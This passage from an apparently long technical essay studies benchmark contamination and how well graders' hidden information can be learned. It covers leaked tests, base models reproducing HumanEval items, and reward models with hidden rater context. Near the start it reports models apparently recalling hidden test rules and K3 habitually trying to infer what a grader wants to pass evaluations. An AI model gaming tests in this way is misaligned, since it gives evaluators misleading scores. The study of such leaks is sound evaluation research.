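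In a second test, the researchers wrote the opening of the model's reasoning so that it would list its instructions. K3.1 Pro listed hidden rules on 34 of 66 tasks, and K3 did so on six. Such an opening can lead a model to make up plausible instructions, so K3's result is a useful indication of how often a model can name a hidden rule by guessing.

K3.1 Pro may have guessed some of the rules. One task asks for a four-part harmonization in the style of a Bach chorale, and K3.1 Pro listed the four vocal ranges that the hidden tests check. The task doesn't give any ranges, but music textbooks do. Another case is harder to explain as guessing. In a calculation of radioactivity in food, K3.1 Pro considered an extra correction and saw a physical reason for it, but left it out because it believed its instructions prohibited it. The task contained no such prohibition, and the result passed the hidden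 tests.

K3 also seems to have had a habit of guessing. LatchBio's *Surfacing Benchmark-Maxxing in Kimi-K3* describes 2,544 attempts by K3 at biology tasks. The model often mentioned a "grader", even when there wasn't one, and spent much of its effort trying to infer what the evaluation's author wanted. If a habit of guessing were enough to produce hidden rules, K3 should have stated more of them on Terminal-Bench. This comparison and K3.1 Pro's behavior on the edited tasks make recall the best explanation for at least some of the rules.

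The model probably picked them up in post-training, the stage after training on large amounts of text. Maier (2026) notes in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that K3.1 Pro is built on the same base as K3 and differs mainly in its post-training, which included much more reinforcement learning.

It is less clear whether the model read the hidden tests or learned the rules from verdicts. A verdict doesn't include the rule, but a model may guess a rule in its reasoning and then pass. Reinforcement learning strengthens that reasoning along with the answer, so after enough repetitions the model might state its own guess as an instruction. This would resemble the memorized false facts described above. Outsiders can't settle the question without knowing what the company trained the model on.

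### Changing a familiar task

If a model relies on memory, its score should fall when someone changes the task. Gavin and Justin Lo built the benchmark MaxxBench on this idea in October 2026. They changed the requirements or the starting code of 89 tasks from the coding benchmark DeepSWE, for example by requiring lowercase filenames, and updated the hidden tests to match.

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* ran two models on both versions. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash solved 75.8% of the original tasks and 62.5% of the modified ones, a drop of 13.3 percentage points. Kimi K3.1 Pro's score fell by 15.8 points, from 83.8% to 68.0%.

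These drops are weaker evidence of leaked tests than the Terminal-Bench results. An extra requirement can make a task harder even for a programmer who has never seen the original. A model that has practiced on many similar tasks may also follow its habits without having seen these ones. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* treats the drops as a sign of overfitting to the benchmark rather than proof that the benchmark's tests entered the training data. A better control would be a second set of changes that are equally demanding but leave the old solution correct. If scores fell only when the old solution became wrong, memory or habit would be a more likely cause than added difficulty.

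### Reading the tests

The clearest evidence that models have read test material comes from base models, which have had the initial training on text but no post-training. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* gave four of them a few solved examples and a question from a benchmark, then let them keep writing after they had answered. Some then wrote out other questions from the same test set, with the correct answers. The researchers counted an item as leaked only if the question, any answer options and the reference answer all matched the test set, ignoring capitalization and spacing.

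ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, a model from the Chinese company Baidu, reproduced 96% of the programming problems in HumanEval with their reference solutions, and 85% of the science questions in OpenBookQA with their answers. MiMo-V2.5-Base reproduced 74% of HumanEval. The other two models reproduced 9% and 7% of HumanEval and none of OpenBookQA. These figures are minimums, since a model may have memorized items that it didn't write out.

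Even an exact match can sometimes come from inference. All four models reproduced 13% to 14% of WinoGrande, a test of paired sentences that differ in one word and have opposite answers. A model that has read one sentence of a pair can work out the other, so the researchers did not count these matches as evidence of a leak.

They also recalculated each model's average score over 20 benchmarks with every leaked item marked wrong. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base fell from 85.2 to 68.6, and from first place to last among the four. The drop overstates how much the model relied on memory, because it could probably have solved some of the leaked items anyway. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, its score fell from 91% to 17%.

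### Two speeds of leaking

Reading a leaked test and learning from its pass/fail results both help only if the grader reuses the test, but reading is much faster. A model that writes the required function name once in a thousand attempts needs about 700 attempts for a 50% chance of passing at least once, while one line of the leaked test contains the name. Real models may need to see that line several times before they remember it, but probably far fewer than 700.

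A model also can't learn a detail from verdicts if the detail never affects them. One HumanEval problem misspells "example" as "examble", and two of the base models reproduced the mistake when they wrote the problem out. No test depends on that spelling, so they couldn't have learned it from any number of verdicts. Nor could a model learn from verdicts to repeat a reference solution word for word when many other programs would pass.

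How often to replace a secret depends on how fast it leaks. If verdicts are the only leak, a long list of checks can safely serve many gradings. If the list itself gets into a training set, a model may know all of it before the first grading, and replacing it protects only later gradings. OpenAI recommends protecting published benchmarks with passwords and adding canary strings, unique markers that let developers find benchmark files and remove them from training data.

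Keeping the tests private doesn't stop every leak through what a model has read. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) classifies leaks by which remedies fail against them, and finds that a private test set stops only the direct kind, in which the test items themselves enter the training data. The model may instead have read the documents the test is based on. This seems to have happened with edit_only, since GPT-5.2 knew the parameter from Django's release notes. New hidden tests for the same Django feature would require the same parameter, so rotating the tests would not have helped.

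Models can also find answers during the evaluation itself. Angulo and colleagues describe a project's version history that still contains the later fix, and an agent that finds the benchmark's answers on the web. Even a test that has never been used can leak this way, so generating new tests doesn't help if the agent can reach their answers too. The evaluator has to isolate the agent from the answers and check the record of what it did.

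## What human raters know and the imitator does not

Human raters have hidden information too, and the same rater often judges new tasks. Suppose doctors compare pairs of treatment plans written by an AI system, one cautious and one aggressive, and an imitator tries to predict which plan each doctor will choose. Some influences on a doctor's choice last for years, such as training, strictness or a preference for caution. Others are specific to one occasion, such as a conversation with the patient, a fact the doctor has just looked up, or a bad mood. An imitator can learn the lasting influences from the doctor's other choices, but not the ones that are new on each occasion.

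Suppose 60% of doctors favour the cautious plan, A, and 40% favour the aggressive plan, B. In 10% of cases, private information reverses the doctor's verdict. Doctors then choose A 58% of the time (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1), so an imitator that isn't told who is rating predicts A and is wrong 42% of the time. An imitator that is given each doctor's preference is wrong only 10% of the time, and more ratings do not lower that error rate.

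The imitator can work out a doctor's taste by assuming the doctor will choose the kind of plan they have chosen most often before.

| Earlier verdicts by the same doctor | Imitator's error rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 42% |
| 1 | 18% |
| 3 | 12.2% |
| 5 | 10.7% |
| Unlimited | 10% |

Five verdicts by the right doctor remove nearly all of the avoidable errors, while a million anonymous verdicts by other doctors remove none.

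### How reward models combine conflicting tastes

Most reward models don't receive the rater's identity as an input, because developers pool comparisons from many people. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) calls such missing information hidden context and defines it as anything that affects people's feedback but is not an input to the model. It can be the rater's identity, the instructions the rater received or a momentary lapse. In the paper's notation, answer a has a utility u(a, z) that depends on the hidden context z, and a person prefers a to b if u(a, z) is greater than u(b, z). A standard reward model has to reduce these varying utilities to one score per answer.

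Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that those scores rank answers by their Borda count, which is the average probability that people prefer an answer to the alternatives. They assume unlimited comparisons between randomly chosen pairs, and a model flexible enough to give any answer any score. The Borda count is named after a voting rule in which a candidate earns a point for every rival that a voter ranks lower.

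This ranking can be misleading. Suppose the doctors also see a plan C, a slightly worse version of B. The 60% who favour caution rank the plans A, B, C, and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. For simplicity, no private information reverses any verdicts.

| Plan | Preferred to A | Preferred to B | Preferred to C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
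| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

Most doctors prefer plan A to either of the other plans, but plan B has the highest average win rate because everyone prefers it to plan C. The reward model therefore scores B above A. When a doctor compares A and B, the model predicts B and is wrong 60% of the time. Without plan C in the data, it would have been wrong 40% of the time. An imitator could avoid these extra errors, even without knowing who is rating, by estimating a separate probability for each pair of plans.

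Raters can also exploit the Borda count by misreporting their preferences. If the cautious doctors claimed to prefer C to B, B's average would fall to 40% and A would come first.

Comparisons also don't show how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises American students on college admissions and could mention the Pell Grant, which helps students from low-income families. Suppose 80% of users have high incomes and lose one unit of utility from hearing about the grant, while the other 20% gain ten units. Mentioning it gains 1.2 units per user on average, but 80% of the comparisons go against it, so the reward model learns to score answers higher when they leave it out. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average utility from comparisons alone.

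The two rankings agree if the hidden context independently adds the same kind of random noise to each answer's utility. Lapses of attention may fit that description, but a division between rich and poor students doesn't.

### A range of scores for each answer

The remedy that Siththaranjan and colleagues propose is distributional preference learning, in which the model estimates a range of scores for each answer. In one version, each answer has a mean score μ and a variance σ², and the probability that a rater prefers a to b is

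Φ((μ_a − μ_b) / √(σ_a² + σ_b²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A large variance means that the answer's score depends heavily on something the model can't see. A summary figure, r², gives the share of all variation in scores that the visible answers explain.

In one test, raters had judged half of the comparisons in a dataset by helpfulness and the other half by harmlessness. The r² was 0.89 for a model trained on the helpfulness half and 0.77 for one trained on the harmlessness half, but only 0.53 for one trained on both. The drop showed that something was missing, even though the model had no labels for which instructions the raters had followed.

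The ranges also helped with jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. An ordinary reward model trained on both halves scored the harmful answer above a safe one for 25.1% of these prompts. A distributional model did so for 32.1% with its usual scores, but for 13.4% when the researchers used a score near the bottom of each answer's range. The distributional model's accuracy in judging helpfulness was 66.2%, compared with 68.2% for the ordinary model.

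However, a range of scores does little to help predict a particular doctor's verdict. The model may learn that doctors disagree about the aggressive plan, but not whether this doctor favors it, so its error rate remains 42%.

### Is disagreement just noise?

Anonymous verdicts cannot show whether raters who disagree fall into sides or whether their disagreement is just noise. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) prove in *What Does Disagreement Mean?* that an even split between two answers is compatible with three situations: every rater may be choosing at random, half may firmly prefer one answer and half the other, or all may see no difference and guess because the form requires a choice.

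Verdicts from the same people on two occasions can distinguish lasting disagreement between raters from other disagreement. In the example, two different doctors disagree about a pair of plans 48.7% of the time, while one doctor judging the pair twice gives different verdicts 18% of the time. If every doctor chose A at random 58% of the time, both figures would be 48.7%. Saravanan and colleagues prove that the gap between the two figures, here 30.7 percentage points, measures the lasting disagreement. With verdicts coded as +1 and −1, this gap equals half the variance between raters' average verdicts.

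Real annotation projects show signs that some of this hidden information is lasting. *Automatic Evaluation of Mental Health Stigma in Online Communication* (2026) reports that a new annotator found stigma in 66.7% of items, while two experienced colleagues found it in 30.0% and 24.7%. If each judged the same number of items, an imitator given only the annotator's identity could predict "stigma" for the newcomer and "no stigma" for the others, and would be wrong 29% of the time. Without the identity, it would be wrong 40% of the time. An annotator's strictness may change, though, and these annotators discussed their disagreements and revised the guidelines, which may have brought their standards closer together.

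*A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026) describes how different groups of three annotators used the same guidelines to look for arguments with unstated premises. One group's agreement on two batches was 0.69 and 0.75, while another's was 0.28 and 0.22, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The paper attributes the variation mainly to who was annotating. A careless annotator could also lower a group's agreement, so low agreement alone does not prove that the group's members had lasting differences in taste.

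*Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of research on annotator disagreement, cites several studies that found stable biases in individual annotators. It also warns that a person's demographic group does not reliably predict their labels. Both points are a reason to base an imitator's predictions more on the rater's own past verdicts than on those of demographically similar people.

Some disagreement is not fixed, because the same rater can judge the same text differently at different times. In *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not*, Shvets (2026) had an expert divide three Sumerian myths into segments and give each segment one of seven labels, then repeat the work months later. The expert divided the texts in much the same places but often changed the labels. An imitator trained on the first attempt would have predicted the second attempt's boundaries much better than its labels.

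### Inferring taste from a few verdicts

*Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (Poddar, Wan and colleagues, 2024) introduces a method that infers a rater's taste from a few of their other comparisons. An encoder turns those comparisons into a probability distribution over z, a short list of numbers that summarises the rater's taste. Using a distribution lets the model represent uncertainty when the comparisons reveal little. A second part of the model scores new answers using z. Training adjusts both parts to predict the same rater's other choices, with a penalty for moving the distribution of z too far from a standard starting point.

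Poddar and colleagues tested the method on simulated users, each of whom cared about one quality, such as helpfulness or honesty. They removed comparisons that all the users agreed on, so a model that ignored which user was judging could do little better than guess.

| Simulated users and language model | Ordinary reward model | Distributional model | Variational model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two users, GPT-2 | 49.8% | 49.6% | 74.8% |
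| Four users, GPT-2 | 53.5% | 52.9% | 61.5% |
| Two users, Llama 2 | 47.2% | 49.5% | 76.4% |

They then reversed some of the earlier answers that the encoder reads. With a quarter of them reversed, the variational model still beat the others. With half reversed, the answers contained no information about the user, and the model did no better than an ordinary reward model. Reversals did less harm when the model had a longer history to read, just as five verdicts reveal a doctor's taste more reliably than one.

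The choice of questions also matters. A particular doctor's taste can't be learned from a pair of plans on which all doctors agree. In simulated robot tasks, Poddar and colleagues had the model choose the questions it predicted would be most informative, and it needed only half as many to perform equally well.

Bahlous-Boldi, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Pareto Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context*, start from anonymous comparisons and point out that distributional models don't capture which preferences are held by the same people. Suppose half of all patients value only the first two steps of a treatment, and the other half value only the third. Each step divides patients equally, so a distributional model cannot distinguish the three steps. But a plan with the first two steps gives one group everything it values and the other nothing, while a plan with the last two gives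 each group something it values.

Their method searches for a set of reward models, intended to include one for each group. It starts with random candidates and puts the recorded preferences in random order. It keeps the candidates that agree with the first preference, then those that also agree with the second, and so on, skipping any preference that no remaining candidate satisfies. The survivor goes into the next round, and the process repeats with a new random order to select another. Random changes to the survivors then produce new candidates. When two groups' preferences conflict, the one that comes first in the order determines which candidates remain, so different orders favour different groups.

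Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues prove that if verdicts contain no noise, the best model for each group is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other model satisfies all the same preferences and more. A few verdicts from a group are then enough to choose its model. In a simple simulation with two groups, their method recovered both groups' preferences, while an older Bayesian method recovered only one. On the jailbreak prompts, their method rated the harmful answer higher 17.6% of the time, or 15.0% with pessimistic scoring. The proof would not cover the doctors, since a tenth of their verdicts are reversed. If several reversed verdicts came first in the order, the method might select a taste that no doctor has.

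Later methods mostly differ in how they represent a user. *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (2025) puts a written persona in the model's prompt. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) represents each user's taste as a combination of common preference patterns and tracks the uncertainty in that estimate. *PerSPL* (2026) supplements each user's few comparisons with a shared pool of responses that aren't labeled by preference or user.

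### How much taste real comparisons reveal

Results with simulated users show that these methods can find lasting tastes, but they don't show that real comparisons contain many. Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, looked for such tastes in real comparisons by giving each user's reward model a part shared by all users and a personal part. One of their datasets, Community Alignment, had 200 users with a median of 225 comparisons each. On it, their model predicted about 67% of new comparisons correctly, compared with 64% for the general reward model it was built on. Removing the personal parts changed its accuracy by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

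Users with more data did not benefit either. For new users, a personal part learned from five comparisons lowered accuracy by 1.2 points, because it mostly fitted noise. A second dataset, PRISM, also showed no reliable benefit.

Eldagla and colleagues checked that the method could find tastes by creating artificial users with known preferences. A model fitted to the right artificial user was 40 percentage points more accurate than one fitted to another user. Adding an artificial preference to the PRISM data raised accuracy from 54% to 83%. The method would therefore probably have found tastes that strong in the real data, but it may have missed weaker ones or ones that take a different form.

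Some earlier evidence for personalisation has also weakened. Eldagla and colleagues could not reproduce the accuracy published for LoRe, a 2025 method. They report that LoRe's developers told them a bug in the data preparation had affected the figures.

These findings are compatible with the large differences between annotators in the stigma project. Those annotators judged one item at a time, so their strictness affected every verdict. When a rater compares two answers, strictness lowers both scores and largely cancels out, so the remaining differences between raters come from what they value.

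### Predicting one scientist's taste

In *Learning Individual Scientific Taste with Privileged Hindsight Distillation* (October 2026), Fan, Wang and colleagues tried to predict which of two research proposals a particular scientist would prefer. Their student language model scores proposals on six criteria, including novelty, depth and generality. It receives only the proposal and the literature available at the time. During training, a teacher model also receives information about what happened afterwards, such as results, citations and follow-up work.

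When the student's judgment differs too much from a reference judgment, the teacher uses the reference to revise the student's written instructions. For example, if the student gave a high novelty score to a proposal whose claims were unsupported, the teacher may add an instruction to require stronger evidence. The system rejects revisions that give away outcomes and keeps the others only if they pass a check on held-out data. This produces a general model of which proposals people prefer, which the researchers then adapt to each scientist.

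Seven quantum-algorithm researchers each compared 25 pairs of proposals, 15 for this adaptation and 10 for testing. A prediction counted as correct only if it was right with the proposals in both orders, and pairs on which the researcher felt confident had more weight.

| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| General model with personal adaptation | 0.693 |
| General model alone | 0.680 |
| Variational preference learning | 0.629 |
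| Language model given the 15 comparisons in its prompt | 0.479 |

Personal adaptation added 0.013, or about one of the 70 test pairs if all have equal weight. That is weak evidence that 15 comparisons revealed much individual taste. But two of the scientists did make opposite choices on some of the same pairs, and a general model can't predict both choices correctly. Fan and colleagues' full method recovered more of these conflicting choices than a simpler adjustment of how much each criterion counts.

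The best score still leaves an error rate of about 31%, and with 70 pairs the true rate could easily be ten points higher or lower. Some errors may come from lasting tastes that 15 comparisons are too few to reveal. Others may come from considerations on the scientist's mind only that day, or from the student misjudging the proposals.

Hindsight improved the general model more clearly. In a test with a smaller language model, the student matched 66.7% of the reference preferences when the teacher had hindsight and 53.3% when it didn't. However, the references came from a panel of language models that also had hindsight, so this test doesn't measure agreement with scientists. For the seven researchers, removing the whole teaching procedure lowered the score from 0.693 to 0.670, or by less than two test pairs. The student can learn from the teacher which kinds of claims generally hold up, but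 when it judges a new proposal, it still has no information about how that project will turn out.

### Contexts that last and contexts that change

The same distinction between lasting and passing information appears in imitation learning, where a model learns to act by watching an expert. In *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022) study experts who have information that is hidden from the learner and stays the same throughout an episode. They prove that the learner can eventually match the expert's average performance under two main conditions: the episode's history must eventually reveal what the learner needs to know about the hidden information, and the learner must be able to recover from its early mistakes.

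The learner also needs the right kind of training. Suppose one of five slot machines is correct for the whole episode. The expert knows which one and chooses it 90% of the time. The learner tries machine 1 and receives a signal that it is wrong, but such signals are correct only 70% of the time. The learner should lower its confidence in machine 1 from 20% to about 10%.

A learner trained only on recordings of the expert can draw the opposite conclusion. Every past choice in the recordings was the expert's, so the learner treats its own first guess as strong evidence for machine 1, and its confidence rises to 79% despite the negative signal. In one of Swamy and colleagues' experiments, such a learner kept repeating its first choice and was right only a fifth of the time, even after 2,000 steps. Learners trained on the consequences of their own actions matched the expert whenever the signals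 contained any information.

An imitator might stand in for a doctor and rate a hundred pairs of plans. If it treats its early predictions as the doctor's verdicts, it will grow more confident in its first guess without learning anything about the doctor.

History is much less useful if the context changes during the episode. Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska (2025), in *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding*, give the example of airline ticket prices. The experts who set profit margins know about seasonal demand and upcoming events, which are missing from the data. The recorded prices also reflect changes in operating costs that the experts didn't know about. Because these costs can affect several prices in a row, an imitator that relies on recent prices may mistake their effects for the experts' decisions. Shao and colleagues avoid this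 by learning from older history, assuming that cost changes at least k steps apart are unrelated.

They prove that over T steps, the imitator's performance falls short of the expert's by at most

T²(cεν + 2δ)

Here ε is the training error, c and ν measure how much the unseen costs interfere, and δ limits how far the experts' hidden knowledge can differ from what we would infer from history. More data can shrink ε, but not δ. This is an upper bound, so the actual shortfall may be smaller.

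In a simulation of ticket pricing, the hidden demand changed about every 30 steps. With k = 1, the imitator came close to the expert. With k = 20, it did little better than a method that ignored hidden demand, because its information was out of date.

Delay would matter for the doctors too. Suppose private information reverses all of a doctor's verdicts on one day in ten, and the doctor compares 20 pairs a day. An imitator that knows the doctor's taste and sees each verdict immediately can be wrong only about the first pair of the day, so its error rate is 0.5%. If the verdicts arrive the next morning, its error rate is 10% again.

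## How to tell which kind of secret a grader has

In the example of the doctors, we knew from the start which influences stayed the same and which were new each time. A developer studying a real grader may have only submissions and verdicts, and has to work out from them whether collecting more would improve an imitator. Four tests can help, though each misses some cases.

### Grade the same submission twice

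The simplest test is to have the grader mark the same submissions twice, independently, and measure how often the verdict changes. This disagreement rate, d, gives upper and lower bounds on the irreducible error.

If a submission passes with probability p, the best predictor's error rate on it, e, is the smaller of p and 1 − p. Two independent gradings of it disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), which equals 2e(1 − e). Averaged over all submissions, the irreducible error is R = E[e] and the disagreement rate is d = E[2e(1 − e)].

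Since e is at most one half, 2(1 − e) is at least 1, so 2e(1 − e) is at least e. The irreducible error therefore can't exceed d. For the other limit, note that the average of e² is at least the square of the average of e. This gives d ≤ 2R(1 − R), and solving for R gives

(1 − √(1 − 2d))/2 ≤ R ≤ d

Thomas Cover and Peter Hart proved the same inequality in *Nearest Neighbor Pattern Classification* (1967) for a predictor that copies the label of the most similar past example. With unlimited data, that example is practically identical to the new one, so copying its label amounts to predicting one grading of an item from another grading of it. Their proof needed some conditions on the data, but Devroye's *On the Inequality of Cover and Hart in Nearest Neighbor Discrimination* (1981) gives a short proof without them.

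The irreducible error is at the lower limit if every submission is equally uncertain, and at the upper limit if some verdicts are coin tosses and the rest are certain. In the course that redraws its checklist for every submission, two gradings of the same submission would disagree 24.5% of the time, so the irreducible error must be between 14.3% and 24.5%. It is actually 18.5%. More gradings narrow the range. For example, predicting a fourth verdict from the majority of three earlier ones would be wrong 22.5% of the time, so the upper limit drops to 22.5%.

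Aggarwal and Hu used two AI judges to flag overly strict tests. When they ran the judges twice with the same prompt, the flag changed on 6 of 138 tasks. This 4.3% disagreement rate puts the irreducible error between 2.2% and 4.3%, though with so few tasks, the true disagreement rate could be from about 2% to 9%. Finer verdicts are also harder to reproduce, and each judge gave the same score from 1 to 4 both times on only about 90% of tasks.

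A grader can have a secret even if its disagreement rate is low. When Aggarwal and Hu replaced the judges' detailed instructions with a single paragraph, each judge gave its original score on only about two thirds of the tasks. The instructions clearly affect the scores, but regrading can't detect them because they are the same on every run.

### Two committees for one paper

The NeurIPS machine-learning conference has twice tested its peer review by having two separate committees grade the same papers. In 2014 it did this with about a tenth of its submissions, and the committees made different decisions on 43 of 166 papers (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021, *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*). When it repeated the experiment in 2021, the committees disagreed on 203 of 882 papers (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023, *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as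 the Field Has Grown?*).

| Experiment | Disagreement rate | Range for the irreducible error | Error rate of always predicting "reject" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 25.9% | 15.3% to 25.9% | 26.2% |
| 2021 | 23.0% | 13.3% to 23.0% | 22.7% |
| 2021, without withdrawn papers | 26.6% | 15.8% to 26.6% | 26.2% |

The upper limits are almost uninformative here, because always predicting "reject" does about as well. The lower limits are more useful. In 2021, even a perfect imitator that saw only the paper would have been wrong at least 13.3% of the time. Konan and colleagues' figure of 80.2% for a perfect predictor isn't directly comparable, because it assumes equal numbers of accepted and rejected papers.

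The last row is there because authors withdrew 118 of the 882 papers after seeing the first reviews, and Beygelzimer and colleagues count these as agreements. Leaving them out probably overstates the disagreement, since both committees would have rejected most of them.

Many of the disagreements were close calls. If the decisions that the committees marked as borderline are treated as compatible with the opposite decision, the 2021 disagreement rate falls from 23.0% to 16.0%. But for 24 papers, each committee was unanimous and the two still reached opposite decisions.

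These experiments can't show how much of the hidden information is fresh, because the second committee had different members. Cortes and Lawrence split the variation in the 2014 scores into three parts: 1.28 for quality that all reviewers recognised, 0.24 for how generous each reviewer was in general, and 1.27 for a reviewer's opinion of a particular paper. An imitator that knows who is reviewing could learn how generous that person is. The opinions may reflect lasting tastes or passing impressions, and separating the two would require the same reviewers to score the same papers again.

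Regrading also misses task-specific secrets. If a benchmark runs the same hidden tests on the same patch twice, the results match and d is zero, even if nobody could have guessed what the tests require. A grader that reuses its random seed or stores its old verdicts would also make d misleadingly zero.

One remedy is to have a second person write new tests for the same task. Suppose two instructors each pick ten of the course's 40 checks at random for the same exercise. They will disagree on 37.5% of submissions that fail one check. The lower limit on an imitator's error rate is then 25%, which is exactly the best imitator's error rate on a new exercise.

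### Plot error against training data

To tell shared secrets from task-specific ones, a developer needs two learning curves, which show how an imitator's error rate changes as its training data grows. One curve is measured on submissions to tasks that are absent from the training data, and the other on new submissions to tasks that are in it.

For submissions that fail exactly one of the course's 40 checks, both error curves fall to zero if all exercises share one list, and both level off at 25% if the list is redrawn for every grading. If each exercise has its own random list, the curve for new exercises levels off at 25%, while the curve for exercises with earlier verdicts keeps falling. The imitator is wrong about 19% of the time after 10 earlier verdicts on an exercise and about 2% of the time after 100.

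The second curve falls only if the extra data includes more verdicts on the same tasks. A developer who collects one verdict on each of 100,000 tasks will see little difference between the curves, even if every task has its own secret.

A gap between the curves means that the imitator has learned something about the old tasks that doesn't apply to new ones. It may have learned only which tasks are easy, rather than what the hidden tests contain. Suppose half of the tasks have a 90% pass rate and the other half have a 10% pass rate. An imitator that remembers only which tasks are easy will be wrong 10% of the time on old tasks, and half the time on new tasks if it can't recognise which of those are easy. The developer can check for this by testing whether the imitator can tell passing from failing submissions to the same task. Near-copies of training submissions can also create a gap, so it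 is best to remove them from the test data.

Plateaus are harder to interpret than gaps, because an imitator that is too simple also stops improving. *A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales* (2019) proposes an error formula that separates this limit from the error intrinsic to the dataset.

The obvious check is to train larger models on the same data. *Learning Curves for Decision Making in Supervised Machine Learning* (2022) calls a plot of error against model size a capacity curve. With enough data and a flexible enough learner, this curve approaches the intrinsic noise. If a model ten times larger levels off at the same error rate, the plateau is less likely to be due to a weak learner. Shum and colleagues found a plateau for SWE-RM, which they built on a model with 30 billion parameters, and such a comparison would make that result more informative.

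*WorldPM* (2025) comes close to this design. It trained models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on about 15 million preferences from public forums. The models became steadily better at spotting deceptive answers as data and model size grew. On questions with well-defined answers, only the larger models improved, so a flat curve for a small model would have been misleading. Results on tests of subjective preference showed no clear trend with either data or size. Hidden tastes would explain that, but so would a difference between the tastes of forum users and those of the tests' raters.

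Bad labels can also stop performance from improving with more data. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports that adding 12 million uncurated preference pairs did not improve an initial reward model, but performance kept rising as curated pairs were added. A developer who saw only the first result might have wrongly concluded that the remaining errors were irreducible.

Extending the curve is not a safe way to estimate the floor either. Suppose an imitator's error rate is 30% after 1,000 examples, 25% after 10,000 and 22.5% after 100,000. The excess over 20% halves each time, so the error rate seems to be approaching 20%. If the last measurement were one percentage point lower, the same calculation would give a floor of about 13%. If it were one point higher, the floor would be about 23%. *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017) confirmed that a floor exists in toy problems, but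 none of the real applications it studied had reached one.

### Give the predictor the secret

If someone can write the secret down, a more direct test is to show it to the predictor and measure how much the predictions improve. Zhou, Arnold and colleagues (2025) did this in *Graders should cheat* with language models that predict human preferences, and they call the extra material privileged information.

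RewardBench is a benchmark of 2,985 prompts in which the model has to pick which of two responses people preferred. Gemini 1.5 Pro was right 88.1% of the time without rating guidelines and 94.4% of the time with them, so its error rate fell by more than half. The researchers had Gemini distil guidelines for ten subsets of the benchmark, using 20 rated responses per subset, and wrote one more guideline by hand for the remaining prompts.

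Each guideline applied to every prompt in its subset, so it works like a shared secret, and 20 verdicts were enough to extract a useful version of it. The best reward models on the leaderboard, which had been trained on preferences, reached 95.1% without the guidelines, as one would expect if the information can be learned from verdicts. The gain from the guidelines may be slightly inflated, because they seem to have been used on the prompts they came from.

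Vibe-Eval, a set of 269 questions about images, has secrets that are specific to each prompt. The researchers tried giving the model grader a reference answer written by an expert, a rating guideline and a description of the image. Reference answers helped most, raising the correlation between the model's ratings and people's by more than 0.20. Image descriptions added at most 0.07 when there was no reference answer.

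However, a gain doesn't prove that the predictor lacked information. One of Zhou and colleagues' examples is a prompt that asks for the integral of ln(x). An answer key makes this easier to grade, but a competent mathematician could work out everything in the key from the question. The key saves the grader some reasoning, and a stronger grader might not need it. Zhou and colleagues suggest that this is why privileged information helped most on hard prompts.

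The same doubt applies to the Olympiad mathematics results in *Graders should cheat*. Giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet worked solutions raised the correlation between its ratings and those of human experts by 0.37, to 0.71. Few models at the time could solve such problems, so much of the gain probably came from sparing the grader the reasoning needed to solve them.

Repeating the test with a stronger predictor can help separate the two explanations. If the gain shrinks, the secret was mostly saving the predictor some reasoning, and if it stays the same, the predictor was probably missing information. On RewardBench, the guidelines added 5.9 percentage points for the weaker Gemini 1.5 Flash and 6.3 for Gemini 1.5 Pro, which points towards missing information, although two models are too few to establish a trend. Flash with the guidelines was about as accurate as Pro without them, so either guidelines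 or a stronger model can produce an improvement of this size.

The gain should also be larger than the variation between runs. When Aggarwal and Hu showed their judges the developers' fix for each task, five flags changed, compared with six when they repeated the run. Seeing the fix made the two judges agree more, but it had no measurable effect on their accuracy.

A developer can identify the kind of secret by training an imitator on many of the grader's verdicts, then checking whether showing it the secret improves its predictions. A secret shared across tasks helps little, because the imitator has mostly learned it from the verdicts. A task-specific secret helps on new tasks but not on familiar ones, and a secret that is new for each verdict helps on both. The test is of little use when nobody can write the secret down, as with a reviewer's taste.

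### Compare submissions that look identical

A test can detect an expert's hidden information even if nobody can state it. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) presents a test for whether experts use information missing from the recorded data. The test looks for cases that are identical in the data but that the expert can still tell apart.

They applied it to doctors' decisions about whether to hospitalize 3,617 emergency-room patients with acute gastrointestinal bleeding. A standard measure, the Glasgow-Blatchford score, estimates risk from nine characteristics, such as pulse and blood pressure. These don't include whether the patient takes blood thinners, which a doctor could find out by asking. Alur and colleagues counted a decision as correct if the doctor admitted a patient who later needed urgent treatment, died or returned to hospital within the study's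 limits, or if the doctor discharged a patient who had none of these outcomes.

The test has four steps:

1. Pair up patients who have the same nine characteristics.
2. For each pair, toss a coin to decide whether to swap the doctors' two decisions, leaving the patients' outcomes as they were.
3. Count the wrong decisions in the resulting data.
4. Repeat the swapping many times and compare these counts with the number of wrong decisions in the real data.

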